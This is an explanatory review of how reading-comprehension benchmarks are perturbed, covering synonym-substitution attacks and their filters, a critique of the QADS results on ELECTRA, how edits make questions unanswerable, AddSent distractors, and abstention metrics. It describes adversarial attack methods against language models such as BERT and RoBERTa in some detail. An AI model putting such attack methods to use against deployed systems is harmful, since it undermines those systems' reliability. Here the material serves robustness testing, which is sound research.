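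Software filters appear to do little to improve a poor list of suggestions. TextFooler filters its substitutes by word and sentence similarity, but only 0.8% of the 49,510 words it swapped in the BERT attacks were replaced by a synonym in the right sense. The share in the unfiltered vector lists is nearly the same, at 0.7% (0.22 in 30). Model-guided search may again lower TextFooler's figure, but Chiang and Lee also tested the common filters separately.

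A word-similarity filter rejects a substitute if the cosine between its word vector and the original word's is below a threshold. Chiang and Lee measured how well such a filter separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad substitute. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

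| Kind of bad substitute | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms from another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A similarity threshold on counter-fitted word vectors removes antonyms, because counter-fitting moves their vectors away from the original word's. It does little to remove synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, because "recommend" has the same vector whether or not "urge" fits the sentence. It is worse than random guessing at removing other forms of the same word, because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore removes the synonyms first.

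Sentence-similarity filters compare vectors for the whole sentence, or for about 15 words around the replaced word. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per news item and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice for these filters. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower, so many nonsensical sentences would pass. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored about as high as synonyms for the right sense.

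This is because the two versions share nearly all their words, and most sentence encoders haven't learned to detect small differences between such sentences. Chiang and Lee found much the same with newer and larger encoders. Two models trained to rate sentence similarity were better at detecting antonyms, but at least one of them still failed to distinguish word senses. The filter is even weaker in BAE, which compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so a series of small changes can move the text far from the original without any single step failing the check.

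A different problem with grammar checkers is that they can miss wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no errors, and put verbs in the wrong form. Per item, they changed an average of 4.37 verbs, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors. It did not flag "IBM to hires even more new workers".

These weaknesses can combine. A stricter version of TextFooler raised both similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, LanguageTool. The high thresholds favoured other forms of the same word, and LanguageTool did not reject them, so the attack mostly produced changes such as "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted".

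### Substitutes from large language models

A large language model can consider the whole sentence and follow instructions about meaning. In LLM-Attack, Wang and colleagues give the model a sentence and one of its words, and ask for 15 synonyms that keep the sentence's meaning and grammar, ranked by how well they preserve the meaning. They still apply a sentence-similarity filter, but because they know its weakness, they use it mainly to catch replies that contain something other than a list of words.

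Many suggested substitutes are poor, even in context. In *ProLex*, Zhang, Chen and Yu (2024) had GPT-4 propose five substitutes for each of 1,000 words in essays by learners of English. Two doctoral students in linguistics accepted 39% of the 5,000 suggestions, rejected 51% and were unsure about the rest. They accepted none of the five suggestions for 320 words.

Their standard was stricter in some ways than a test builder needs. They rejected "conquering obstacles" as a replacement for "defying obstacles" because the phrase occurs only once in a corpus of 400 million words, though a reader would understand it. The standard was too lenient in other ways. They accepted "rely on" for "trust", reasoning that trusting a person entails relying on them, but "Whom did the king trust?" and "Whom did the king rely on?" could have different answers.

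GPT-4 is now old, and newer models probably do better. Builders can also split the work between models. *Conceptizer* (2026) asks Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to each list up to 15 single-word substitutes for a word in its sentence, including doubtful ones. A third model, gpt-oss-120B, then judges the suggestions. Unlike a similarity threshold, this model can assess whether a substitute makes sense in the sentence, although it can also make mistakes.

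Kostić and colleagues instead had Llama 3.3 70B reword each benchmark item in one go. They told it to preserve specialist terms, but it did not do so reliably. In the Maslow question, it renamed the right answer and also changed a wrong option, "Expectancy-value" (a theory of motivation), to "Anticipation-benefit".

For SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues reworded the passages as well as the questions, and told the model to leave the answer's wording in the passage unchanged. The gold answer can therefore still be copied from the passage, but it may no longer be correct. The model also listed every word it changed and its replacement. A person could check this list fairly quickly, but Kostić and colleagues don't report doing so.

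## What happened when SQuAD 2.0 questions were rewritten with synonyms?

Lin, Miao and colleagues (2020) applied the whole procedure, from word filters to WordNet synonyms, to SQuAD 2.0. Their paper, *Commonsense knowledge adversarial dataset that challenges ELECTRA*, presents the resulting set of more than 5,000 questions, called QADS (Question and Answer Dataset with common knowledge of Synonyms). They used it to test ELECTRA, then one of the best reading-comprehension models. The largest version of ELECTRA scored 87.85% on SQuAD 2.0 and 22.25% on QADS, and they concluded that ELECTRA "has little ability to handle commonsense knowledge of synonyms".

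The paper reports a remarkable fall of nearly 66 points from swapping synonyms, but it lacks much of the information needed to interpret that result. Other evidence about models of the time also makes the conclusion doubtful.

### How the researchers built QADS

The questions and passages came mainly from the SQuAD 2.0 development set, which covers 35 articles. Lin and colleagues used NLTK and spaCy to filter out stop words and numbers and to check for proper nouns, and treated the remaining words as candidates. They then looked up synonyms in WordNet, but they describe this step only for nouns, so most or all of the swapped words were probably nouns.

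They chose between senses using an enhanced version of Lesk, a method that compares a word's context with its dictionary entries. In one example, the question about a passage on the parliament of the Australian state of Victoria is "What is the term of office for each house member?" WordNet has fourteen senses of "house", including a dwelling and a legislative assembly, and only the assembly fits here. On their data, the method picked the right sense 48.7% of the time. Using the whole paragraph as context raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. They also tried UKB, a system that finds senses through links between dictionary entries, but its accuracy ranged from 39% to 54% depending on the subject, so they mostly kept Lesk.

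Some of the new questions had one word replaced with a synonym, and others had every candidate word replaced. Replacing all of them is risky when the software picks the right sense of a word only half the time. If a question has three candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that all three senses are right is about 0.5³, or one in eight.

The quality of the set therefore depended on people. The researchers hired native English speakers who had a bachelor's degree or were studying for one, and gave them spreadsheets in blocks of 2,000 to 2,200 questions. The workers marked whether each synonym was correct for the word it replaced, and could add synonyms of their own. They also had to flag certain problems:

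- The original question made no sense.
- The word belonged to an idiom.
- The word belonged to a fixed phrase, such as "according to" or "in favor of".
- The word was part of a longer name.
- The original question was ungrammatical but fixable, for example by adding a missing verb. About 5% of SQuAD questions were like this.

Lin and colleagues paid workers only if they had done at least 90% of their checks properly, and rechecked a random 15% to 20% of the work themselves. They also tried to match workers to subjects, using WordNet to identify the two main subject areas of each batch.

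This was more careful than the attacks that relied on software filters alone. But the workers' main task was to judge synonyms, and the instructions in the paper don't include answering the new question from the passage and comparing the result with the key. A correct synonym can still produce an ambiguous question. The paper's first example of equivalent questions is "Which direction did Romans use to drift through the Rhine?" and "Which way did Romans use to drift through the Rhine?" "Way" can mean "direction", but here it could also mean a method of travel, such as a raft.

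The paper doesn't report how many questions the workers checked, how many they rejected, or what happened to the flagged questions. It also doesn't report how many of the final items have one word replaced and how many have several.

### The scores

Lin and colleagues tested three sizes of ELECTRA. They trained each model on SQuAD 2.0 and ran it on both sets. Then they trained each model further on 80% of QADS and tested it on the other 20%.

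| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | QADS | QADS, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Small | 70.1% | 20.3% | 21.32% |
| ELECTRA-Base | 83.27% | 22.15% | 25.64% |
| ELECTRA-Large | 87.85% | 22.25% | 25.93% |

The abstract compares scores of 88% and 26% for the large model, but the 26% is the score after further training. The paper calls these figures accuracy without defining the term. They are probably exact-match scores, because the instructions for the *ELECTRA* code list expected exact-match scores of 70.1%, 83.7% and 88.1% on SQuAD 2.0.

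The three models have surprisingly similar scores on QADS. ELECTRA-Large has about 24 times as many parameters as ELECTRA-Small and beats it by nearly 18 points on SQuAD 2.0, but by only 2 on QADS. If the difficulty were knowing synonyms, the larger model should have a clearer advantage. Further training on roughly 4,000 questions of the same kind raised the large model's score by less than 4 points, even though some of those questions may have been other versions of the test questions. These small differences could mean that something in the test items or the scoring held the scores down, such as answer keys that didn't match the new questions.

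### Different questions before and after

ELECTRA-Large scored 87.85% on the full SQuAD 2.0 development set, but QADS contains rewritten versions of only some of those questions. Lin and colleagues don't report a score on the original versions of just the rewritten questions, so readers can't count flips, the cases in which a model answers the original question correctly and the perturbed one wrongly.

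This mismatch probably explains only part of the drop. The development set has 11,873 questions, so a score of 87.85% means about 1,440 errors. If QADS contains one rewritten version each of 5,000 questions, and all of those errors were among them, ELECTRA-Large would still have answered about 3,560 of the 5,000 originals correctly, or 71%, and the drop would be 49 points instead of 66. The drop could be smaller if QADS contains several versions of the same questions, because difficult originals could then count more than once.

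A model can also score low on a test set because the questions were selected using a model. Although the paper's title calls the set adversarial, the procedure in the paper has no step where the researchers ran ELECTRA and kept the questions it failed. QADS therefore doesn't appear to come from model-guided search.

Bad synonyms must account for some errors, but probably not most. Suppose the workers wrongly approved one synonym in ten, which is roughly what the payment rule allowed, and each question had three replaced words. Then 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the questions would contain at least one bad synonym. That would be a serious fault in a test set, but ELECTRA-Large answered 78% of the QADS questions wrong.

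Lin and colleagues write that human readers see little difference between QADS and SQuAD 2.0 questions, but they report no test in which people answered them. A human score would have helped show whether errors came from flawed questions or from weaknesses in the model.

### Did ELECTRA decline to answer?

Half of the questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set are unanswerable, so a model that always abstains scores about 50%. ELECTRA-Large's score of 22.25% on QADS is less than half of that. Lin and colleagues don't report what share of QADS is unanswerable, how often ELECTRA abstained, or how they scored abstentions.

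The scores allow a rough estimate of the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in QADS. *ELECTRA_large_discriminator language model fine-tuned on SQuAD2.0* gives results for one copy of ELECTRA-Large, which scored 84.7% exact match on the answerable questions in the development set and correctly abstained on 89.5% of the unanswerable ones. If ELECTRA abstained equally well on QADS, then at most 22.25 / 89.5, or about a quarter, of QADS could be unanswerable, even if it got every answerable question wrong. A larger share would mean that the synonyms had made ELECTRA attempt questions it had previously left unanswered. This seems unlikely, because a word that doesn't match the passage should make an answer look less certain.

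QADS probably consists mostly of answerable questions, then, and under standard SQuAD scoring a model gets no credit for abstaining on those. ELECTRA may have been especially prone to abstain because of its training. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained it to label each word in a sentence as original or replaced, after a small network had swapped some of the words for plausible alternatives. For example, the network might turn "the chef cooked the meal" into "the chef ate the meal". Clark and colleagues suggest that this training may be particularly useful for SQuAD 2.0, where the model must distinguish answerable questions from fake ones.

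A WordNet synonym that sounds slightly wrong in its sentence looks much like one of these replacements. ELECTRA might therefore treat the question as fake and abstain, even if it interprets the synonym correctly. That would still be oversensitivity, but training the model on more synonyms wouldn't fix it. The researchers could have tested this by counting abstentions, or by requiring the model to give its best answer to every question.

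Two findings cast doubt on this explanation too. Training on thousands of mostly answerable questions should have taught ELECTRA to abstain less, but its score hardly improved. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed that most reading-comprehension models fail to notice small changes in wording that make a question unanswerable, which suggests that they abstain too rarely.

### What models of the time knew about synonyms

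SQuAD already tests synonyms, which appeared in a third of the questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled by hand. If ELECTRA-Large failed 78% of such questions, as it did on QADS, it would get about 26% of the answerable questions wrong for that reason alone, and couldn't score more than 74% on them. The published copy scored 84.7%. A model with "little ability" to handle synonyms couldn't have done so well, though ELECTRA could still have trouble with some of them, because the original questions may contain other clues that the rewriting removed.

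*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) tested synonyms more directly. It used CheckList, a collection of short tests of particular skills, on RoBERTa-Large, a model similar in size to ELECTRA-Large. In one item, the passage describes Samuel as very intelligent and Samantha as very happy, and the question is "Who is joyful?" After training on SQuAD 1.1, RoBERTa failed only 0.3% of the basic synonym tests, where guessing between the two names would fail half. It did far worse with some opposites, failing 99.7% of the time when the passage said that Emma was more cautious than Ethan and the question asked who was more brave.

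The synonym test uses common words in very simple sentences, so it doesn't show that RoBERTa would do well on QADS. RoBERTa was also trained only on answerable questions, so it had not learned to abstain. But the result makes it unlikely that the best models of 2020 generally lacked knowledge of synonyms.

Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, found that BERT gave some of the same words when prompted for synonyms of a word, such as "cheap", as it did for opposites. They also labelled SQuAD 2.0 questions that BERT, RoBERTa and two versions of a related model, ALBERT, had answered correctly or incorrectly. Questions that required commonsense knowledge made up 22% to 25% of those answered correctly and about half of those answered incorrectly.

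But they counted synonym questions separately from commonsense ones. Questions in neither category made up more than half of the correct answers and about 30% of the errors. If the categories don't overlap, synonym questions made up about 20% of the errors and up to about a quarter of the correct answers. So synonyms don't seem to have been a particular weakness, though other kinds of background knowledge were. Lin and colleagues treat synonyms as a form of commonsense knowledge, which hides this difference.

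Kwon and colleagues also tried adding the missing knowledge to the text. Of 684 SQuAD questions that involved synonyms or commonsense knowledge, 244 had a relevant fact in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They inserted the fact into the question or passage and retested the models. Scores rose significantly on the questions that the models had got wrong and fell slightly on the ones they had got right. Some of that rise was inevitable, because scores on questions the models had already got wrong had little room to fall. Still, the same experiment would have suited QADS. If ELECTRA could answer the Rhine question once the text explained that "way" meant "direction", its original error would probably have come from not knowing the synonym.

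### Two related tests of BERT

Some of the same researchers had run similar tests on BERT. In *Commonsense Knowledge + BERT for Level 2 Reading Comprehension Ability Test*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2019) rewrote 100 SQuAD questions by hand. BERT's exact match score was 71.8% on SQuAD and 38.6% on the rewritten questions, but the edits went well beyond replacing words with synonyms. For a passage stating that snow covers the top of Mount Fuji, they changed "What does the top of Mount Fuji have?" to "What color does the top of Mount Fuji have?" This changes the answer from "snow" to "white", which isn't in the sentence, so a model that copies its answers from the text can't give it.

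The second test was closer to QADS. In *Testing QA Systems' ability in Processing Synonym Commonsense Knowledge*, Sigdel, Lin and colleagues (2020) replaced nouns in SQuAD 2.0 questions with synonyms to make 11,000 new questions. They also used a form of Lesk, which drew on both WordNet and ConceptNet. They report that BERT-Base scored 74.98% on the original benchmark and 63.24% on the new questions, a drop of about 12 points.

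Lin and colleagues cite this test, giving BERT a slightly different score of 63.6%, as evidence that BERT handles synonyms much better than ELECTRA. They add that about 20% of BERT's correct answers were lucky hits, but don't explain how they identified them. Without those, BERT would score about 51%, still more than twice ELECTRA's score. But the two models answered different sets of questions, so the scores can't show which one handles synonyms better.

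On the unedited SQuAD 2.0, Clark and colleagues list exact-match scores of 88.0% for their best ELECTRA model and 79.0% for the large version of BERT. It would be strange if the same kind of edit lowered the better model's score by 66 points and a weaker model's by 12. ELECTRA may have had an unusual weakness, such as abstaining too often, or the two test sets may have differed in quality or scoring. Human-checked paraphrases of SQuAD questions also cause much smaller drops than QADS did.

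QADS is now mainly of historical interest, since ELECTRA is tiny by current standards. The paper by Lin and colleagues has only two citations in Scopus, an index of academic literature. Nobody appears to have reproduced the result or reused the questions, which don't seem to be publicly available. Without a public copy, other researchers can't count how often ELECTRA declined to answer or ask people to answer a sample.

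## When does a substitution make a question unanswerable?

A question is answerable if its passage, or other material supplied with it, contains an answer. The workers who checked QADS mainly judged whether each synonym fitted the word it replaced. A substitution can pass that check and still invalidate the original answer, because every content word in a question sets a condition the answer must meet. In "Who repaired the lighthouse?", the answer must be someone who repaired something, and the thing repaired must be the lighthouse. If a substitute changes one of these conditions, the passage may answer the new question differently or not at all.

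### Five edits to one question

Take another invented passage: "A storm damaged the wooden lighthouse at Carn Point in 1871, and Jonas Pell repaired it the next spring. In 1890 the town replaced it with a stone lighthouse, which no storm has ever damaged." The question is "Who repaired the wooden lighthouse at Carn Point after the storm of 1871?" and the gold answer is "Jonas Pell". Here are five ways to change it:

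| Edit | Kind of change | Does the passage answer the new question? |
|---|---|---|
| "repaired" to "damaged" | opposite | No. It names nobody who damaged the lighthouse. |
| "Carn Point" to "Dunn Head" | different name | No. It doesn't mention Dunn Head. |
| "storm" to "hurricane" | narrower term | Unclear. Most readers would still answer Jonas Pell, but the storm may not have been a hurricane. |
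| "1871" to "1890" | different date | No. It mentions no storm in 1890. |
| "wooden" to "stone" | false presupposition | No. There was no stone lighthouse in 1871. |

After each edit, "Jonas Pell" still looks like a good answer because he is the only person in the passage and most of the question still matches the text.

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. The last question in the table presupposes that the stone lighthouse was standing in 1871 and that someone repaired it. The most helpful reply would correct the mistake, but a benchmark that accepts only a span of text or "no answer" cannot reward a correction.

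A broader term is often safer than a narrower one. The answer to "Who repaired the wooden building at Carn Point after the storm of 1871?" is still Jonas Pell, if there was only one wooden building. But broader terms are risky in questions about totals. The answer to "How many storms have damaged the stone lighthouse?" is none. If "storms" becomes "disasters", the question can no longer be answered from the passage, since a fire may have damaged the lighthouse.

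Changing a number in an arithmetic problem usually changes the answer but leaves the problem answerable. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) relies on this to test for memorised answers. It changes one number in a problem and counts how often a model still gives the original answer.

Even replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always change the answer. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edit clues in logic puzzles, for example by changing "right" to "left" in "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book". They then run a solver, a program that works out the answer from the clues, to check whether the answer has changed. Some puzzles about ordering objects kept their answer through four such edits, because the remaining clues were enough to determine it. There is no equivalent program for checking edits to a Wikipedia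 paragraph.

### What makes SQuAD's unanswerable questions unanswerable

A substitution could reproduce by accident many of the methods that crowdworkers used to write SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of these questions and sorted them by what was wrong:

| What is wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A name, number or date differs | 21% | The passage gives a projection from the third report on climate change, and the question asks about the fourth. |
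| A word is the opposite of one in the passage | 20% | An extinction let rainforests spread, and the question asks what led to their decline. |
| The question conflicts with the passage in some other way | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave away unconditionally. |
| A negation is added or removed | 9% | Hospitals outsource some pharmacy work, and the question asks which work they never outsourced. |
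| Nothing in the passage meets a condition in the question | 4% | Troops left a city and came back, and the question asks when they left for good. |
| The passage simply doesn't say | 24% | Researchers linked a bacterium to the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it. |
| Nothing, because the question has an answer | 7% | |

The opposites, negations, and changed names, numbers and dates make up half of the sample, and changing a single word can produce any of them.

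### When an unanswerable question gains an answer

The same edits can also make an unanswerable question answerable. The bacterium in the table is *Y. pestis*, and the passage reports a conclusion about it by "Schuenemann et al." in 2011. The question "Who discovered Y. pestis?" has no answer in the passage. If a method replaces "discovered" with a loose substitute such as "studied", Schuenemann becomes a correct answer, but the answer key still requires the model to abstain. Changing "fourth" to "third" in the question about the climate report would have the same effect.

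Substitutions probably make unanswerable questions answerable less often than they make answerable questions unanswerable. An answerable question can lose its answer when any of its conditions changes, but an unanswerable one usually gains an answer only if the edit fixes the condition that the passage doesn't meet. Welbl and colleagues judged that an altered unanswerable question would likely remain unanswerable, and they excluded from their search any questions on which the model abstained. But they took their replacement words from a large collection. A method that takes replacements from the passage, perhaps to bring the question closer to its wording, is more likely to make an unanswerable question answerable.

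### Breaking a question to write a distractor

Some researchers break questions on purpose. Jia and Liang did so to write the distracting sentences that they added to SQuAD passages. Their AddSent method starts with a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" and has four steps:

1. Replace nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, and names and numbers with nearby words in a set of word vectors. This turns "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign".
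2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the gold answer. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the true answer.

The approved sentence goes at the end of the passage. Since it is about NBC and foreign distribution, it doesn't affect the answer to the original question about ABC and domestic distribution.

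Adding a distracting sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. They had matched most of the question's words but did not account for the ones that differed. Short questions were less likely to cause errors. Of the questions that one model, BiDAF Ensemble, still got right, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. After one word of a short question is changed, the added sentence has few words in common with the original question.

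Unlike a synonym swap, an AddSent edit must change the question's meaning. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had fooled BiDAF Ensemble and found one where the edit failed to do so. It had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the added sentence contradicted the true answer. The error rate is low partly because of the crowdworkers in the last step. Word vectors, though a poor source of synonyms, also work well here because they put rival names such as ABC and NBC close together.

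### Making unanswerable questions in bulk

*A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (Gautam, Zhang and Klakow, 2023) uses similar edits to train models to abstain. One kind of edit replaces a noun, verb or adjective with its opposite from WordNet, so "When did Beyonce start becoming popular?" becomes a question about when she became unpopular. If several words have opposites, the method keeps the version that scores as most natural under GPT-2, a small language model. The other kind replaces a name with another name of the same type from the same passage, so a question about Beyoncé's age when she met LaTavia Roberson becomes one about her age when she met Kelly Rowland.

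They skip three kinds of question when swapping opposites, because the new question would still have an answer:

- In "How big are ostrich eggs?", the adjective belongs to the question word. "How small are ostrich eggs?" asks for the same measurement.
- "Is botany a narrow science?" is a yes-or-no question. Replacing "narrow" with its opposite turns a yes into a no, or the reverse, but a passage that answers one version usually answers the other.
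- "Does communication with peers increase or decrease during adolescence?" offers two choices. Swapping one of them for its opposite only repeats the other.

Even with these exclusions, many of the edited questions kept an answer. Three people judged questions on 100 SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs and rated 78% of the edited questions unanswerable. Gautam and colleagues describe several ways in which the edits fail, and each affects the answer key differently:

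- A passage names three composers who drew on the traditional music of their homelands, and the question asks what kind of music two of them used. Swapping in the third composer leaves the answer unchanged.
- "Chopin's father married who?" becomes "Chopin's mother married who?" The passage still answers it, but the answer is now the father.
- A passage gives November 2006 as the North American launch date of a video game and "the following month" as the date in Japan. When the question changes from North America to Japan, a reader can work out the answer, December 2006, but a model can't copy it from the text.

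An antonym or a changed name therefore doesn't always make a question unanswerable, and a synonym doesn't always keep it answerable.

The judges also rated only 83% of the crowdworkers' own unanswerable questions as unanswerable, compared with 93% when Rajpurkar and colleagues checked a different sample. The difference in samples may explain part of this gap, but people also disagree about which questions are answerable. Agreement among the three judges was 0.67, where 1 would be perfect. Questions with false presuppositions may be especially hard to judge. One edited question asks when Christopher Columbus began splitting up the large high schools in the Bronx. No passage could supply a date, but a well-informed reader might consider "he didn't" an answer.

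Automatic edits also tend to produce easier unanswerable questions than people write. When Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested models on SQuAD questions mixed with unanswerable ones generated by Jia and Liang's rules, the best model scored 89.6 F1. The same kind of model scored 67.6 when crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions. A model can learn to recognise a few fixed kinds of edit without learning to check whether a passage supports an answer.

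### Searching for changes that a model ignores

Welbl and colleagues used edits of this kind to test BERT. A model that uses the whole question should abstain when a changed word removes the answer, so they searched for changed questions on which BERT still gave its original answer. They replaced either a word with another of the same part of speech, such as changing "patronized" to "betrayed" in a question about the monks of Italy, or a name with another of the same type, such as changing "Italy" to "Las Vegas". The replacements came from the Wikipedia text in SQuAD's training set, which supplied over 5,000 names per type on average.

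The search tries a random selection of replacements, keeps the five most promising versions, and can change those again for up to six rounds. It stops when BERT gives the old answer a higher probability than it did for the original question. This criterion is strict, since a model that kept its answer with slightly less confidence would pass. The change from Fort Caroline to Robert Oppenheimer came from the search over names, presumably because the software that labels names put both in the same category.

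The search over ordinary words succeeded on more than 60% of questions with only one round and 32 candidate replacements, and on 95% with a larger search budget. The search over names succeeded on 54.7% with six rounds of 256 candidate replacements each.

These rates include changes that a careful reader could ignore too. This is how Welbl and colleagues classified the 100 successes of each kind that they checked:

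| | Ordinary words | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: a different answer or none | 51% | 84% |
| Makes no sense | 24% | 5% |
| Same answer as before | 15% | 5% |
| Ungrammatical | 10% | 6% |

In one of the same-answer cases, "annual" fees had become "every year" fees. If the shares in the table hold for all the successes, the search over ordinary words found a valid failure on about 0.95 × 51%, or 48%, of questions, and the search over names on about 0.547 × 84%, or 46%. Checking validity therefore removes most of the difference between the two searches' success rates. Both estimates are probably a little low, because the search stopped at its first success, and a question with an invalid change might also have a valid one.

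BERT's answers clearly didn't depend on parts of many questions. Given a passage on the Normans and a question about their religion, it answered "Catholic orthodoxy" with a probability of 0.78. Given the same passage and a question about computer-science proof systems from an unrelated article, it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.84. RoBERTa, a better-trained model of similar design, did better, with the search over names succeeding on 34.5% of its questions.

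Recent open models still sometimes give a question's old answer after an edit has changed it. Thatikonda and colleagues also made single edits that changed a puzzle's answer, and tested seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, all much smaller than today's leading models. The models gave the old answer 3% to 24% of the time on puzzles about ordering objects, and 16% to 42% of the time on problems that ask whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. Some of these answers will be ordinary reasoning errors that happen to match the old key.

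### Changes to the passage

A question can also lose its answer when the passage changes. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) built the test set AdvRACE from RACE, a multiple-choice reading benchmark based on exam questions. One attack they tried was paraphrasing each passage's sentences with a model that rewrites text to fit a grammatical template. They gave 50 of these items to professional annotators, with "unanswerable" as an extra option, and the annotators chose it for 15. In 13 of those cases the paraphrase had lost key information, and in the other two the text made no sense.

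Si and colleagues left paraphrasing out of the final test set, and their scores support that decision. RoBERTa got 83.7% on the original items and 72.3% on the paraphrased ones, a drop of 11.4 points. A version given only the answer options, without the passage or question, got 39.8%. If 30% of the paraphrased items were unanswerable and RoBERTa did no better on them than it could from the options alone, its score would fall by 0.3 × (83.7 − 39.8), or about 13 points, which is more than the whole drop. The 30% is uncertain because it comes from a sample of only 50, but unanswerable items could easily explain the result without any weakness in the model.

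Shortening a passage can also make a question unanswerable. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) pairs 800 answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions with unanswerable ones about the same paragraph, and cuts long paragraphs to 150 words. It keeps an answerable question only if the answer is still at its original position in the shortened text. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes information deliberately, deleting one example from a solvable language puzzle to make it unsolvable. In both cases, each unanswerable item is paired with a closely matched answerable one, so a model can't tell them apart by topic or style.

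### How a broken item is scored

If an edit makes a question unanswerable but the builder keeps the old answer key, a model that correctly abstains is marked wrong. Suppose a builder rewords 100 answerable questions and 10 of them become unanswerable. A perfect reader answers 90, abstains on 10 and scores 90%, while a model that ignores every changed word gives the old answer each time and scores 100%. The builder can correct this by finding those 10 questions and changing their answers in the key to "no answer".

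A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 always returns a span, so it cannot respond correctly to a question that a substitution has made unanswerable. On SQuAD 2.0, a model that correctly abstains on such a question gets the same score as one that gives a completely wrong answer.

A single F1 score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, propose also reporting the false-answer rate, which is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers, and the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions that it declines. They tested 13 language models on 614 questions about hospital scan reports. Doctors wrote the questions without seeing the reports, so about a quarter have no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick had nearly the same F1,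 0.717 and 0.710, but Sonnet answered 11.7% of the unanswerable questions and Maverick answered 22.7%. Across all the models, the false-answer rate ranged from 11.7% to 26.0% and the over-abstention rate from 5.7% to 20.2%.

Sinha and McDonald also split any change in F1 into two parts. Let *s* be a model's score on a question before some change and *s′* its score afterwards, let *n* be the number of questions, and let *E* be the set of answerable questions that the model answers both times. Then

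change in F1 = (1/*n*) Σ (*s′* − *s*) over questions in *E* + (1/*n*) Σ (*s′* − *s*) over all other questions.

The sum over *E* measures how much the model's answers got better or worse, and the other sum measures the effect of changes in whether it answers at all. This split is used to compare prompts, but it would also suit reworded questions. Suppose a model's F1 on 100 answerable questions falls from 0.85 to 0.70 after rewording, and it now abstains on 12 questions it used to answer perfectly. Those abstentions account for 0.12 of the fall, and worse answers account for the other 0.03. The builder should then read the 12 questions, because the model may have been right to decline some of them.

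### Why models abstain under attack

Models also abstain when the answer is still there. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, SpanBERT, on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. They then added distracting sentences to the passages, much as Jia and Liang had done. All the test questions were answerable. These are RoBERTa's F1 scores:

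| Training | Original passage | With distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 70.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 84.8 | 58.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, not allowed to abstain | 91.4 | 75.1 |

RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0, which teaches models to abstain, seemed less robust than RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 1.1, but it did better when Tran and colleagues ruled out abstaining. With abstaining allowed, it switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of questions and to a wrong answer on only 8.0%. It often rejected the distracting sentence but failed to return to the sentence that answered the question. The other two models showed the same pattern.

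Tran and colleagues suspect that these models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and decide from that sentence alone whether there is an answer. To test this, they added a sentence that repeats the question almost word for word, with a "not" before its first adjective and a false answer. The true answer was still in the passage, but F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, and the models switched from a correct answer to abstaining on 38% to 45% of questions. This fits their explanation well, but the models also switched to wrong answers on about a fifth of questions, so something else must also be involved.

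The habit makes sense given the training data. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted a sample of SQuAD 2.0 questions and found that half were unanswerable because of a negation, an opposite, or a changed name, number or date. A model can do well on such questions by finding the closest sentence in the passage and abstaining if one word doesn't fit. A model trained this way might also abstain when a synonym swap leaves one word that doesn't match the passage, even if it would recognise the synonym elsewhere. ELECTRA may have done this on QADS.

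Changing the prompt can make current language models abstain more often, even without special training. When Sinha and McDonald added one example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had two answerable ones, 12 of the 13 models declined more of the answerable questions. Together, the models withdrew 272 answers, three-quarters of which had scored at least 0.5 F1. A test builder who compares scores before and after rewording should therefore keep the prompt and its examples the same.

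Average scores can hide such shifts. When Tran and colleagues added distracting sentences to passages for unanswerable questions, BERT's F1 fell by only 2.9 points. But it began answering 10.4% of the questions it should have declined, and stopped answering another 7.4%.

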